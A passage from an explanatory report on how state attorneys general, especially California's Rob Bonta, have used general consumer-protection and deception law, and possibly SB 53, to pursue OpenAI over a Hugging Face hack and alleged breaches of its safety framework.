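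Officials in other states also looked to general law. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that its actions may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Most states have no equivalent of SB 53, so their officials had little alternative. California has SB 53, and Bonta may have another way to hold OpenAI to its promises. When the company restructured in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with it that included security commitments and a committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report.

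Bonta's choice fits the prediction that enforcers would prefer general deception law to the compliance duty, though the prediction did not include a nuisance claim. The Hugging Face case is an imperfect test of that prediction because the state had an actual attack to punish, which gave it reason to use broad laws anyway. The GPT-5.3-Codex case is a better test because OpenAI was accused only of breaking its framework, and the state has taken no public action on it. Both cases involve the same prominent company in the act's first year, so they are weak evidence of how often developers break their frameworks or what happens when a less prominent one does.

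On 22 November Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter and wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the allegations by then. If the suit gives the state access to the internal records that the state says OpenAI withheld, Bonta could compare them with the framework and seek to add a claim under SB 53.
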